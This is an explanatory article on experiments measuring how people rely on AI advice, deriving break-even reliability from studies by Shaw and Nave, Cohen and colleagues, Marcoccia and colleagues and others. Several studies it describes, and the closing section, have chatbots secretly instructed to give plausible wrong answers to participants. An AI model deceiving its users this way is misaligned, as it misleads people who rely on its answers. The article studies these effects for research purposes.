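# Why studies of human reliance on AI must report how often the assistant was right

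## What studies of reliance on AI measure

Reliance on AI is whether people take or set aside an artificial-intelligence system's advice when the final decision is theirs. Researchers study it mostly through experiments in which they give people questions with known answers, show some participants an assistant's answers, and compare how often people are right with and without the assistant. The assistant may be a chatbot, or a model that recommends whether to grant a loan. The difference in accuracy depends just as much on how often the assistant was right on the questions asked as on how people treat its advice. In many experiments, the researchers chose how often the assistant would be right.

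### A typical experiment

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a typical experiment, in which 100 university students each attempted ten visual puzzles. Each puzzle showed a grid of figures with one panel missing, and students chose the missing panel from eight options. They earned 10 shekels for every correct answer. Twenty students worked alone, and four other groups of twenty saw an AI model's answer beside each puzzle. One of these groups saw only the answer. The other three also saw, respectively, a written explanation, a heatmap of the image regions that had influenced the model, and the probability the model gave to each option. The students who worked alone got 24.6% right, about twice the rate expected from guessing. The four assisted groups got between 53.5% and 60.5% right, with no statistically significant differences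 among them.

Four quantities describe such a result.

| Term | Meaning | In the puzzle experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted accuracy (H) | Share of questions people answer correctly without the assistant | 24.6% |
| Assisted accuracy (A) | Share of questions people answer correctly when the assistant is available | 53.5% to 60.5%, depending on the group |
| AI-alone accuracy | Share of the same questions the AI answers correctly with no participant involved | 60% |
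| Assistant reliability (r) | Share of the study's questions on which the assistant's answer was correct | 60% |

The last two rows agree here because the students saw answers that the models had produced beforehand. They can come apart when participants hold a conversation with a chatbot, since the answer then depends partly on what they type. (Psychologists also use "reliability" for the consistency of a test, which is a different matter.)

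Cohen and colleagues set the 60% themselves by picking ten puzzles so that the displayed answer would be right on six and wrong on four, although one of their two models had scored 87.9% on the wider set of test puzzles. They also preferred hard puzzles, including some that most participants in an earlier study had failed, so the 24.6% partly reflects their selection too. Both choices are sensible, since people don't need advice on easy puzzles and have no errors to catch if the assistant is always right. Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, did something similar with loan applications. Their model was 85% accurate in their own evaluation, but they sampled the twelve test cases so that it was right on eight.

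Accuracy measures whether people's answers were right, so researchers need other terms to describe what people did with the advice. The *follow rate* is the share of cases in which a person's final answer matches the assistant's advice. It is hard to interpret without knowing which cases were counted. For example, the students who saw written explanations followed 84.2% of the model's correct answers, but that rate leaves out the cases in which the model was wrong. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, count only the cases in which the person's own answer differs from the AI's, because the person has no choice to make between them when they agree.

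*Over-reliance* is taking the assistant's advice when one's own answer was better. *Under-reliance* is rejecting the advice when it was better. Many authors use the words more loosely. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice, whatever the person would have answered alone. The stricter definition seems preferable, since someone who would have been wrong anyway loses no accuracy by copying a wrong answer. A high rate of following advice does not prove over-reliance. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of research on AI explanations, points out that even total reliance may be beneficial where the automation far outperforms the person.

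### One stage or two, between groups or within a person

In the puzzle experiment, participants saw the advice together with the question. This one-stage design, also called concurrent, records only each person's final answer. If that answer matches the advice, the person may have followed the assistant or may have reached the answer unaided.

A two-stage design removes part of this ambiguity by having people answer alone, then see the advice and decide whether to revise, so the researcher can see when they switch. In *Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024), for instance, participants saw twenty profiles of individuals and predicted whether each earned more than $50,000 a year. They stated their confidence in each prediction, saw the AI's suggestion, and then decided again. Researchers still cannot infer reliance when the first answer already matches the advice, as *Biased Minds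 Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes.

Most recent studies use two-stage designs. Raees and Papangelis found them in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed and one-stage designs in four, with some papers using both. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) describes two drawbacks of two-stage designs. In many real workflows, people aren't asked for an independent judgement before they see the AI's advice, and people who have committed to a first answer may anchor on it, meaning they stay closer to it than they otherwise would.

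Researchers must also decide whom to compare. A between-group comparison uses different people with and without the assistant, and relies on random assignment to make the groups alike. With twenty people in a group, a handful of unusually good solvers can move the average. A within-person comparison measures each participant against their own unaided performance, which controls for differences in ability. Two-stage designs always allow this comparison, on the same question. One-stage designs allow it if each participant answers some questions with the assistant and some without, but the two sets of questions must be equally hard.

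Cohen and colleagues tried both approaches. Besides the five-group experiment, they had 27 students answer up to sixteen puzzles in stages. These students were right 37.0% of the time at first and 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer. That is a gain of about 13 points, compared with 29 to 36 points in the between-group comparison. The evidence does not show that anchoring caused the smaller gain, because the puzzles and the students also differed, and each block of the staged experiment stopped early once a student's first answer had differed from the model's four times.

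Well before chatbots, researchers in aviation and process control studied when pilots and plant operators would leave a task to an automatic system and when they would take it back. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) traces the idea that reliance follows from trust in a system's reliability to work by Muir in 1987, Lee and Moray in 1994, and Lee and See in 2004. Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 paper on the use, misuse and disuse of automation belongs to the same tradition. Psychologists contributed the judge-advisor experiment, in which a "judge" forms an opinion, hears an advisor and then gives a final answer. The two-stage design replaces the advisor with an AI and takes most of its measures from that experiment. The most recent studies use chatbots. In *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, for example, Shaw and Nave used hidden instructions to randomise whether the chatbot was right.

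### People who copy every answer

A confound is a factor that varies along with the one under study and could produce the same result. If the patients who receive a new drug are also younger, their quick recovery may come from the drug or from their youth. In reliance experiments, the factor under study is usually how people treat advice, and the assistant's reliability is the confound.

The limiting case makes this plain. Imagine participants who copy every answer the assistant gives, without reading the question. They are right exactly when the assistant is right, so their assisted accuracy equals its reliability:

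A = r

Suppose participants who would score 50% on their own accept every answer an assistant gives. If the assistant is right on 90% of the questions, they score 90%, and the experimenter reports that AI raised accuracy by 40 points. If it is right on 10%, they score 10%, and the experimenter reports that AI lowered accuracy by 40 points. It would be a mistake to read the gain as evidence of skilled collaboration or the loss as evidence of a new laziness, because the participants behaved the same way both times and only the assistant's accuracy, which the experimenter chose, was different.

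Jakubik and colleagues state that as the share of advice people follow approaches 100%, their accuracy converges to the AI's, whatever they know about the subject. Schoeffer and colleagues give the example of ten yes-or-no decisions on which the AI is right seven times. A person would score 70% by adopting every recommendation and 30% by reversing every one.

Real participants do not copy every answer, but their scores can be close to those of someone who does. In the puzzle experiment, a student who copied all ten of the model's answers without looking at the puzzles would have scored 60%, and the four assisted groups averaged between 53.5% and 60.5%. If Cohen and colleagues had chosen ten puzzles on which the model was right only once, the student who copied would have scored 10%, well below what students scored on the original set without the model.

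We also can't infer how much people relied on the AI from their final accuracy, because very different behaviour can produce the same score. Schoeffer and colleagues show that when an AI is right on 70% of yes-or-no decisions, a person with a final accuracy of 70% could have followed anywhere from 40% to 100% of its recommendations. Over ten decisions, a person who follows 40% overturns all three of the AI's errors but loses that gain by also overturning three of its seven correct answers. This person scores the same as someone who follows every recommendation, although a designer would need to do opposite things to help them.

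### Three questions behind one accuracy figure

Readers, and sometimes researchers, treat the difference between assisted and unassisted accuracy as the answer to three separate questions: whether the assistant helps people on the tasks in the study, whether people defer to it too readily, and whether they would do better with it in ordinary use.

The difference does show whether the assistant helped. Its reliability belongs in that measure, since being right more often is one way of being helpful. The assistant helped these students on these puzzles by a wide margin. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* defines a more demanding standard, *complementarity*, as a person with AI assistance outperforming both an unassisted person and the AI alone. Only the group that saw probabilities met it, scoring 60.5% against the AI's 60%, and half a point among twenty students is weak evidence.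 In another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, which used verbal logic questions and a model that was again right 60% of the time, participants who saw the model's written explanations scored 72.5%, while the other three groups scored below 60%. People can therefore improve on the assistant's answers, but in these experiments they mostly did not.

The accuracy difference is a poor guide to whether people defer too readily. Guo and colleagues show how the usual reasoning leads to contradictory conclusions. When people with an AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, researchers conclude that people relied on the AI too little. But when the same researchers trace the errors, they often find that people accepted wrong advice, and conclude that they relied on it too much.

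In the puzzle data, students who saw written explanations answered incorrectly on about one of the six puzzles where the AI was right. On the four where it was wrong, they found the right answer only 16.2% of the time, so they failed on more than three. Overall, they got about 57% correct, which is below the AI's 60% and suggests they relied on it too little. But more than three quarters of their errors were on the puzzles with wrong advice, which suggests they relied on it too much. Neither comparison accounts for what the students could have done alone. The unaided group solved only a quarter of its puzzles, so many students who accepted a wrong answer probably could not have found the right one themselves.

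Guo and colleagues resolve the contradiction by separating how often people follow the AI from how well they choose when to follow it. The second is *discrimination*, the ability to tell the assistant's correct answers from its incorrect ones. A person may follow advice at a reasonable overall rate but still accept incorrect advice and reject correct advice. To detect this, researchers need separate results for correct and incorrect advice, and preferably each person's initial answer.

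Outside the laboratory, people decide when to consult an assistant and bring their own questions, on which it may be right far more or far less often than in an experiment. They may also know the subject or have something to lose. Raees and Papangelis report that 20 of the 22 studies in their review used laypeople or crowd workers, and that seven simulated the AI instead of building one. About half of the studies acknowledged the limits of testing laypeople on tasks in which they had no expertise or stake.

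It can be hard even to guess whether the experiment overstates or understates the assistant's value. The model that was right on 60% of the selected puzzles might be right on nearly 90% of ordinary ones, and then the experiment would seem to understate its value. But ordinary puzzles are probably easier for people too, which leaves the assistant less room to help. To find out, researchers would have to measure both how often people are right without the assistant and how often the assistant is right, on the questions people actually bring to it.

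## How assisted accuracy depends on how often the assistant is right

Someone who copies every answer is as accurate as the assistant. Most people copy some answers, reject others and sometimes don't look at the assistant's answer at all, so their accuracy depends less on the assistant's. A short formula describes how much less, and readers can use it to estimate what an experiment's results would have been with a better or worse assistant.

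### A weighted average

Suppose a study has 100 questions and the assistant is right on 70 of them. People answer 80% of those 70 correctly, which makes 56 correct answers. On the 30 questions where the assistant is wrong they manage only 30%, which makes 9. Their assisted accuracy is 65%. In general:

A = r·A1 + (1 − r)·A0

As before, A is assisted accuracy and r is the assistant's reliability, so 1 − r is the share of questions the assistant gets wrong. A1 is people's accuracy on the questions the assistant gets right, and A0 is their accuracy on those it gets wrong.

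For people who copy every answer the assistant gives, A1 is 100% and A0 is zero, so the formula reduces to A = r. For people who ignore the assistant, A1 and A0 both equal their unassisted accuracy, H, so their accuracy doesn't depend on how often the assistant is right.

The same formula can be written as A = A0 + r·(A1 − A0), which is a straight line in r. When the assistant is never right, people score A0. Each extra 10 percentage points of reliability adds a tenth of the gap between A1 and A0.

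For a finished study the formula is true by definition, because it only combines accuracy on two groups of questions. It becomes a prediction when we use the measured A1 and A0 with a different r. This assumes that A1 and A0 stay the same as reliability changes, but they may not, since people who notice frequent errors could become warier. It also assumes that the assistant's errors don't fall mainly on the harder questions.

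### A chatbot that was right half the time

Shaw and Nave, of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, posted the preprint of their chatbot study in January 2026. It covers three experiments with 1,372 participants. They preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance.

Participants answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people immediately think it costs 10.

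Participants with access to AI had a chat window in the survey, running OpenAI's GPT-4o. They could type anything into it or ignore it, and they wrote their own final answers. When they asked about the current puzzle, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, each with a short rationale. A random draw decided which answer it gave for each puzzle, and participants did not know about the manipulation.

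The random draw is a strength of the design because the same puzzles appear among those the chatbot got right and those it got wrong. The difference between A1 and A0 therefore comes from the chatbot's answers, not from the difficulty of the puzzles.

In Study 1, 359 people came to a university laboratory. The 121 who worked alone answered 45.8% of the puzzles correctly. The other 238, who had the chatbot, answered 71.0% correctly when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. So a correct chatbot raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points, and a wrong one lowered it by about 14 (the abstract gives 15).

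These percentages cover every puzzle the assisted group attempted, including those on which they never opened the chat. Participants opened it on 54.4% of the puzzles where the assistant was set to be right and on 52.8% of those where it was set to be wrong. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), the school's own summary, mistakenly presents the 25-point rise as the effect on people who consulted the chatbot. The effect on them must have been larger. If an unopened chat window doesn't affect accuracy, the whole gain came from the puzzles on which people opened the chat, where it averaged about 46 points. By the same reasoning, the loss averaged about 27 points on the puzzles where people opened the chat and got a wrong answer.

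Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They treat the gap between A1 and A0, here 39.5 points, as its behavioural signature. The gap is worth reporting because, if the assumption above holds, it doesn't depend on how often the experimenters made the chatbot err. But it measures only how strongly people's accuracy depends on the chatbot, not whether they are better off with it. People who copied every answer from an assistant that was right 99% of the time would show the largest possible gap, and nearly all of them would be better off. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a more accurate system can be the best choice.

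Combining the two figures shows whether the chatbot helped overall. The chatbot was wrong on about half of the puzzles, so pooled accuracy was about 51%, which is about 5 points above the 45.8% that people scored alone. Readers can easily miss this improvement because the paper's main message is about surrender.

The formula also gives estimates for other levels of reliability. Shaw and Nave tested only the 50% case, so the other rows are calculated from their A1 and A0.

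| Assistant reliability (r) | Assisted accuracy (A) | Difference from working alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 31.5% | −14.3 points |
| 20% | 39.4% | −6.4 points |
| 36% | 45.8% | none |
| 50% | 51.3% | +5.5 points |
| 90% | 67.1% | +21.3 points |
| 100% | 71.0% | +25.2 points |

An experimenter who set the chatbot to answer 20% of the puzzles correctly would have reported that AI made people worse at reasoning, while one who set it to 90% would have reported a 21-point gain in accuracy.

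Changes in confidence also need to be compared with changes in accuracy. At the end of Study 1, participants rated their overall confidence in their answers on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 65.3 for those who worked alone and 77.0 for those with the chatbot, a difference of 11.7 points. Confidence was not significantly lower among people who happened to face more wrong answers. Shaw and Nave stress that confidence rose even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. However, accuracy rose too, so some of the extra confidence was justified. If we read the scale as the percentage of answers people expected to have right, those working alone overestimated themselves by about 20 points and those with the chatbot by about 26. On that reading, the chatbot increased overconfidence by roughly 6 points, about half the rise in confidence.

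### Break-even reliability

The row with no difference in the table is the *break-even reliability*, the level at which assisted and unassisted accuracy are equal. To find it for any study, set A equal to H in the formula:

H = A0 + r·(A1 − A0)

Subtract A0 from both sides and divide by the gap:

break-even reliability = (H − A0) / (A1 − A0)

For Study 1, the break-even rate is (45.8 − 31.5) / (71.0 − 31.5), or 14.3 / 39.5, which is about 36%. The numerator is the 14.3 points of accuracy people lose when the assistant is wrong, and the denominator adds the 25.2 points they gain when it is right. The assistant therefore raises their average accuracy if it is right more than about 36% of the time.

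Nave, quoted by Wharton Executive Education, wants AI that improves people's answers when it is right without making them worse when it errs. With such a system, A0 would be at least as high as H, so the break-even reliability would be zero or lower, and the system would improve accuracy if it was ever right. At the other extreme, an assistant could be so confusing or distracting that people did worse with it than alone, even when it was right. A1 would then be below H, and if A0 was lower still, the break-even reliability would be above 100%, which no assistant can reach.

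Participants in Study 1 lost accuracy when the chatbot was wrong and gained more when it was right, so neither extreme describes them. The chatbot therefore fails Nave's standard, but it still improves overall accuracy as long as it is right more than about 36% of the time. Nave's standard is the better goal for a designer, because an assistant that meets it is safe even if no one knows how reliable it is. But it is a poor test of whether people are currently better off with the assistant, since human advisers, reference books and calculators with a mistyped digit would also fail it.

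The 36% break-even is estimated from three percentages, each with sampling error. If we treat them as independent, the 95% range for the break-even is roughly 26% to 46%. The chatbot's 50% is above this range, though the true range is probably somewhat wider because each participant contributed several answers.

### What moves the break-even point

How often people consult an assistant makes little difference to how accurate it must be for them to break even. If everyone in a group opens the chat on every question, adding an equal number of equally able people who never open it halves both the average gain and the average loss, because the newcomers neither gain nor lose from the chatbot. The ratio of gain to loss stays the same, so the break-even does too.

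In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, participants who worked without incentives and opened the chat at least twice had a gap of about 50 points between A1 and A0, compared with 38 for the whole group without incentives. If we assume that these frequent users would have done as well alone as the group's average, both they and the whole group have a break-even of 31%. Frequent use increases the benefit of an assistant that is right more often than this and the harm from one that is right less often.

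How accurate an assistant must be to help people depends on how accurate they are alone. If people pick some questions at random, copy the assistant's answers to those, and work out the rest themselves, their accuracy on the copied questions is the assistant's accuracy, r, instead of their own, H. They gain if r is above H and lose if it is below, so their break-even is H however many questions they copy. Someone who would be right 46% of the time alone needs an assistant that is right more than 46% of the time.

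The participants in Study 1 did better than that, since they would have broken even with an assistant that was right only 36% of the time. So they were selective in how they used the chatbot. They may have opened it mostly when they were stuck, or rejected some wrong answers after reading them. Alone, people got 54.2% of the puzzles wrong, and a correct chatbot reduced that by 25.2 points, a net 46% of the errors. They got 45.8% right, and a wrong chatbot reduced that by 14.3 points, a net 31% of the correct answers. The break-even point fell below H because the share of errors that correct advice fixed was larger than the share of correct answers that wrong advice spoiled.

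### Why better-motivated people need a better assistant

In Study 3, Shaw and Nave recruited 450 people online and tried to make some of them think harder. One group earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they were right. The other group received no bonuses or feedback. Everyone had the chatbot on all the puzzles except one, which came at a random point in the sequence and measured their accuracy without it.

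The first column of the table repeats Study 1 for comparison. Shaw and Nave report the first three rows, and the fourth for Study 3. The other values are calculated from their figures.

| | Study 1 | Study 3, no incentives | Study 3, incentives and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted accuracy (H) | 45.8% | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Accuracy when the assistant is right (A1) | 71.0% | 68.5% | 81.0% |
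| Accuracy when the assistant is wrong (A0) | 31.5% | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Assisted accuracy, chatbot right about half the time | 51.3% | 49.6% | 63.3% |
| Gain when the assistant is right | 25.2 points | 26.1 points | 16.8 points |
| Loss when the assistant is wrong | 14.3 points | 11.7 points | 18.7 points |
| Break-even reliability | 36% | 31% | 53% |

The chatbot was right 50% of the time for both groups. Without incentives, people scored 49.6% with it and 42.4% alone, so it helped by about 7 points. People given incentives and feedback scored 63.3% with it and 64.2% alone, so the benefit disappeared. The break-even accuracy, at which the chatbot neither helps nor hurts, was below 50% for the first group and just above 50% for the second.

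The motivated group was more accurate in every row that reports accuracy, including the row for wrong advice. Because they were more accurate on their own, the assistant had to be right more often to help them. People who already get 64% of the puzzles right have fewer errors that correct advice can fix and more correct answers that wrong advice can spoil, and both differences raise the break-even point.

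The higher unassisted accuracy seems to account for the whole rise in the break-even. Without incentives, correct advice prevented a net 45% of the errors people would have made alone, and wrong advice led them to get wrong 28% of the answers they would have had right. With incentives and feedback, the figures were almost the same, at 47% and 29%, so on this measure the motivated participants used the chatbot about as well as the others. If we keep the first pair of figures and change only the unassisted accuracy, from 42.4% to 64.2%, the break-even is about 52%.

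Participants' scores without the chatbot complicate Shaw and Nave's conclusion that incentives and feedback reduce cognitive surrender. They base this conclusion partly on the finding that motivated participants rejected wrong advice much more often. Those participants also scored about 15 points higher than the unmotivated group when the chatbot was wrong, but they scored about 22 points higher when they had no chatbot. Compared with working alone, wrong advice therefore lowered their scores more than it lowered the unmotivated group's. A study that compared only the two assisted groups would not have shown this.

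These results are not a reason to keep people unmotivated. By the formula, an assistant that was right 90% of the time would raise the motivated group's accuracy by 13 points, to about 77%, and the unmotivated group's by 22 points, to about 65%. An assistant would help the unmotivated group and hurt the motivated one only if it was right between 31% and 53% of the time. At 40%, for example, it would raise the unmotivated group's accuracy by about 3 points and lower the motivated group's by 4 or 5.

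Study 2 tests the opposite case, in which time pressure makes people worse on their own. Shaw and Nave gave 228 of the 485 participants 30 seconds for each puzzle and set no limit for the rest. On the single puzzle without the chatbot, accuracy was 32.6% under time pressure and 46.9% without it. With the chatbot, accuracy was 38.9% and 51.9% respectively, so the benefit was slightly larger under time pressure.

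Shaw and Nave also report accuracy separately for right and wrong advice among people who opened the chat at least twice. With unlimited time, these people were correct 80.0% of the time when the advice was right and 20.4% when it was wrong. Under time pressure, the figures were 71.3% and 12.1%. To match each group's unassisted accuracy, the assistant would therefore have to be right about 44% of the time with unlimited time and 35% with the timer. This comparison is rough because people chose whether to use the chat, and those who did may differ from the average participant in how accurate they are alone. Still, the difference is in the expected direction, since people with no time to think can get by with a less accurate assistant.

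### One question per person

The break-even figures from Study 3 are much less certain than those from Study 1. Each participant answered only one puzzle without the chatbot, so unassisted accuracy is estimated from about 212 answers in one group and 238 in the other. (The paper's methods section lists the larger number for the group with incentives, but one of its figures and the standard errors indicate the reverse.) The 95% interval for unassisted accuracy runs from 57.7% to 70.7% with incentives and from 36.1% to 48.7% without.

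H affects the break-even more than A1 or A0 does, so this matters a good deal. The same rough calculation as for Study 1 gives overlapping ranges of about 13% to 49% without incentives and 33% to 72% with them. We can be confident that incentives and feedback made people better on their own, because that difference is far too large to be chance. The best estimate is that the break-even rose from 31% to 53%, but the data are also compatible with a much smaller rise or none. The motivated group's 0.9-point deficit with the chatbot is well within the noise, so it does not show that the chatbot harmed them.

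Asking more unassisted questions would easily have fixed this. If each person had answered three puzzles alone and four with the chatbot, the interval for H would have been a little over half as wide, though the figures for A1 and A0 would have been somewhat less precise.

### The 70% threshold for warning systems

Automation researchers have long asked how reliable an aid must be to be better than no aid. The best-known answer, from a 2007 synthesis by Wickens and Dixon, is about 70%. They studied *diagnostic automation*, systems that monitor a situation and raise an alert, such as a warning that two aircraft are on course to come too close. Reliability here is the share of all cases that the system classifies correctly, either by raising a valid alert or by correctly not raising one.

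*Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a technical note for the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes how Wickens and Dixon estimated the reliability at which an aid neither helps nor hurts performance. They collected 16 studies in which people had done a task both without an aid and with an imperfect one. People could always see the raw information, and they knew from training or instructions that the aid made mistakes. Wickens and Dixon scored each of the studies' 35 comparisons 1 if performance was significantly better with the aid, −1 if it was significantly worse and 0 if there was no significant difference, with scores of 2 and −2 for a few stronger cases. They then fitted a straight line relating the scores to the aid's reliability. The line crossed zero at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

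Wickens and Dixon's line estimates the break-even differently from the formula. It covers many groups and tasks and gives the reliability at which aids switched from harmful to helpful on average, whereas Shaw and Nave's figures give a break-even for one group of people on one task.

Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis more strictly. They objected that a score based on statistical significance depends on how many people took part, since even a trivial difference can be significant in a large study, so they used the size of each effect, measured in standard deviations. They also dropped seven of the 16 studies, mostly because these had no suitable comparison with unaided performance, and added three others. With 34 comparisons from 12 studies, the line crossed zero at 65% reliability. This was close to the earlier estimate, but the 95% confidence interval now ran from 39% to 72%, which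 is too wide to be much use as a standard. Reliability accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in how much the aids helped.

The evidence that unreliable aids do harm is also limited. All the comparisons in which performance was worse with the aid came from two studies by the same research group, using similar tasks. Rein and colleagues point out that without those two studies, the line would never reach zero, so there would be no threshold.

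Aids with nearly the same reliability can have opposite effects in different tasks. In a visual search task, an aid that was right 67% of the time improved performance by about three standard deviations. In a task of operating unmanned aircraft, an aid that was right 64% of the time made performance worse by between 0.4 and 0.8 standard deviations. The effect also depends on the kind of error the aid makes. Two aids in a flight simulation were both 60% reliable. One caught every problem but raised many false alarms, and performance fell by more than two standard deviations. The other never raised a false alarm but missed most of the problems, and one measure of performance fell by about one standard deviation while another rose slightly.

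Break-even reliability depends on H, A1 and A0, which all change with the people and the task, so no single threshold can hold everywhere, and the 36% from Study 1 doesn't contradict Wickens and Dixon's 70%. Shaw and Nave used puzzles that mislead more than half of the people who try them alone and that have an unlimited number of possible wrong answers. An assistant that is right 36% of the time on such puzzles provides useful information. On a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally common, the same 36% would be worse than tossing a coin. Unaided people should score at least 50% on questions like that, so anyone who copies the aid at random needs it to be more reliable than 50%. Many of the older studies also measured speed, or performance on a second task done at the same time. An alarm that interrupts a pilot worsens performance on these measures even if the pilot correctly dismisses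 it, and the accuracy formula doesn't include that effect.

A designer applying a threshold also has to decide what counts as a case. Rein and colleagues asked whether an air traffic control tool that predicts conflicts between aircraft was reliable enough to put on controllers' main displays. When they gave the tool credit for every pair of aircraft it correctly did not flag, including pairs that were never close to a conflict, its reliability was above the top of their confidence interval. When they gave it no credit for not flagging pairs, its reliability was below the bottom of the interval.

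## Choosing the questions and the assistant's errors

To measure how wrong advice affects people's accuracy, researchers need an assistant that makes some errors. They can decide at random whether it will answer each question correctly, pick questions that it gets wrong, or take questions from real use and keep whatever errors it makes. The choice of method determines which parts of the accuracy formula they can estimate.

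Shaw and Nave randomly assigned right and wrong answers to the same puzzles, so a single figure for unassisted accuracy is a fair baseline for both. This makes random assignment the best way to measure the effect of a right or wrong answer to a given question. It can't show how often a real assistant would err on such questions, and people may react differently to scripted errors than to real ones.

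Researchers who pick questions that a model gets wrong can use the model's real mistakes. If a study contains only such questions, it measures the harm from wrong advice but not the benefit of right advice. Researchers can add questions the model gets right, as Cohen and colleagues did with their puzzles, but the two sets may differ in difficulty.

Only a sample of questions from real use shows how often the assistant is right in practice, and so whether people are better off with it. Studies that use such a sample need many participants, because good assistants make few errors. If an assistant is right 95% of the time, someone who answers 20 questions will see one wrong answer on average.

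Researchers have used both scripted and real errors. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) sorts earlier experiments by where the AI's errors came from. In one, people solved mazes with simulated advice. In another, participants saw deployed language models' confident wrong answers to trivia questions.

### Six questions about films

For *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) chose questions that their model would get wrong. They ran five experiments, four of them preregistered, with 3,132 participants in total. Every participant got the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo* and the vehicle that Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Online text rarely mentions such details, so a model trained mostly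 on that text tends to invent an answer. Participants typed their answers and could always decline to give one.

The assistant was Step 3.5 Flash, a language model from the company StepFun. In Study 1a, participants with AI access could press a button to send the question to the live model, which failed to reply about 10% of the time. In Studies 1b, 2 and 3, the button instead showed one of three replies that the model had given to that question in Study 1a. In Study 4, one of these replies appeared automatically beside each question. In Studies 2 to 4, some participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money if they declined to answer.

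| | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1a | 35.7% | 6.4% | not reported | not reported |
| Study 1b | 43.6% | 2.6% | not reported | not reported |
| Study 2, no payment | 17.3% | 1.4% | 27.6% | 10.0% |
| Study 2, payment | 21.1% | 1.8% | 33.4% | 17.3% |
| Study 3, no payment | 31.7% | 1.7% | 27.8% | 10.5% |
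| Study 3, payment | 40.7% | 7.8% | 26.9% | 16.0% |
| Study 4, no payment | 34.5% | 1.2% | 27.1% | 7.2% |
| Study 4, payment | 39.3% | 7.1% | 27.1% | 14.3% |

With AI available, people almost stopped saying "I don't know" (a category that also includes blank and nonsense answers). Across Studies 2 to 4, unpaid participants answered 27.5% of questions correctly on their own and 9.2% with the AI. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that the AI must therefore have replaced some answers people would have got right, as well as giving them something to write when they had no idea.

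The fall in accuracy understates the damage, because a wrong answer and "I don't know" lower accuracy equally. In Study 4, unpaid participants answered 38% of the questions wrong without the AI and 92% with it. Under the payment rule, which treats wrong answers and "I don't know" differently, the average paid participant would have lost between 3 and 7 cents over the six questions without the AI, and between 36 and 39 cents with it.

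Only Study 2 asked about confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100. Unpaid participants averaged 29.6 without the AI and 75.9 with it. If we read the scale as a percentage chance of being right, those without the AI were close to accurate, since they got 27.6% right, while those with it overestimated themselves by about 66 points. Among paid participants, average confidence was 37.7 without the AI and 73.5 with it.

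Payment made people rely on the AI less. On average, they asked for advice on 4.93 of the six questions in Study 2 when money was at stake and 5.44 when it was not, and on 4.53 and 5.27 in Study 3. With the AI available, payment raised accuracy by 5 to 8 points in all three studies. Without the AI, payment raised accuracy only in Study 2. Payment also made people with the AI somewhat more willing to say "I don't know" in Studies 3 and 4, but they still said it far less often than people without the AI. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that the AI would weaken the effect of payment on "I don't know" answers, but none of the three studies supported this.

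Only one of the model's 18 stored replies, that the turtle is green, is clearly right by the study's answer key. The assistant's reliability, r, was therefore about 6%. It could be slightly higher, because the key accepts "white" for a football kit that one reply describes as white with dark blue trim. Someone who copied every reply would have scored about 6%, and the unpaid participants in Study 4, who saw a reply beside every question, scored 7.2%.

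When r is this low, assisted accuracy is nearly the same as A0, people's accuracy when the assistant is wrong. For unpaid participants, A0 was between about 4% and 9%, depending on how many accepted the one right reply. The study can't estimate A1, their accuracy when the assistant is right, so it can't give a break-even reliability. The break-even would be about 21% if A1 were 95% and about 36% if A1 were 60%. Both figures take A0 as 9.2% and assume that people working alone would do as well on the questions the assistant got right as on those it got wrong.

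A different model would have changed the result. In July 2026, Marcoccia and colleagues put the six questions to ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All three failed on Monica's vehicle, the hardest question. By the study's answer key, ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash answered five of the six questions correctly, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered at least three correctly. Someone who copied every answer from ChatGPT-5.5 would have scored 83%, about three times what people scored alone.

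Marcoccia and colleagues say they used Step 3.5 Flash because it was almost always wrong on these questions, and that they were not trying to estimate how accurate AI assistants are. They argue that the fall in "I don't know" answers therefore can't be sensible delegation, although that depends on what participants could know about the assistant. They leave open whether these answers would fall as much if the AI were usually right, in which case the fall would often be an improvement.

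### A helpful assistant that became deceptive

Researchers can also instruct a capable model to give wrong answers, so they do not have to find questions it fails. Møller, Bassignana and colleagues (2026) did this in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*. They gave 917 people three rounds of three questions about online videos. The videos covered the 2025 Louvre robbery, the history of the Olympic Games and the 2023 loss of the Titan submersible. Some participants had videos of less than a minute, and others had videos of one to five minutes.

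One group had only the videos. A second also had a chatbot, Gemini 3 Flash, that could access the videos' content. A third had the same chatbot, but in the last round hidden instructions made it give plausible wrong answers. Participants learned of this only after the study. The chatbot was right in 84% to 97% of its replies in the helpful rounds and in 8% to 10% in the deceptive round, counting refusals to answer as right.

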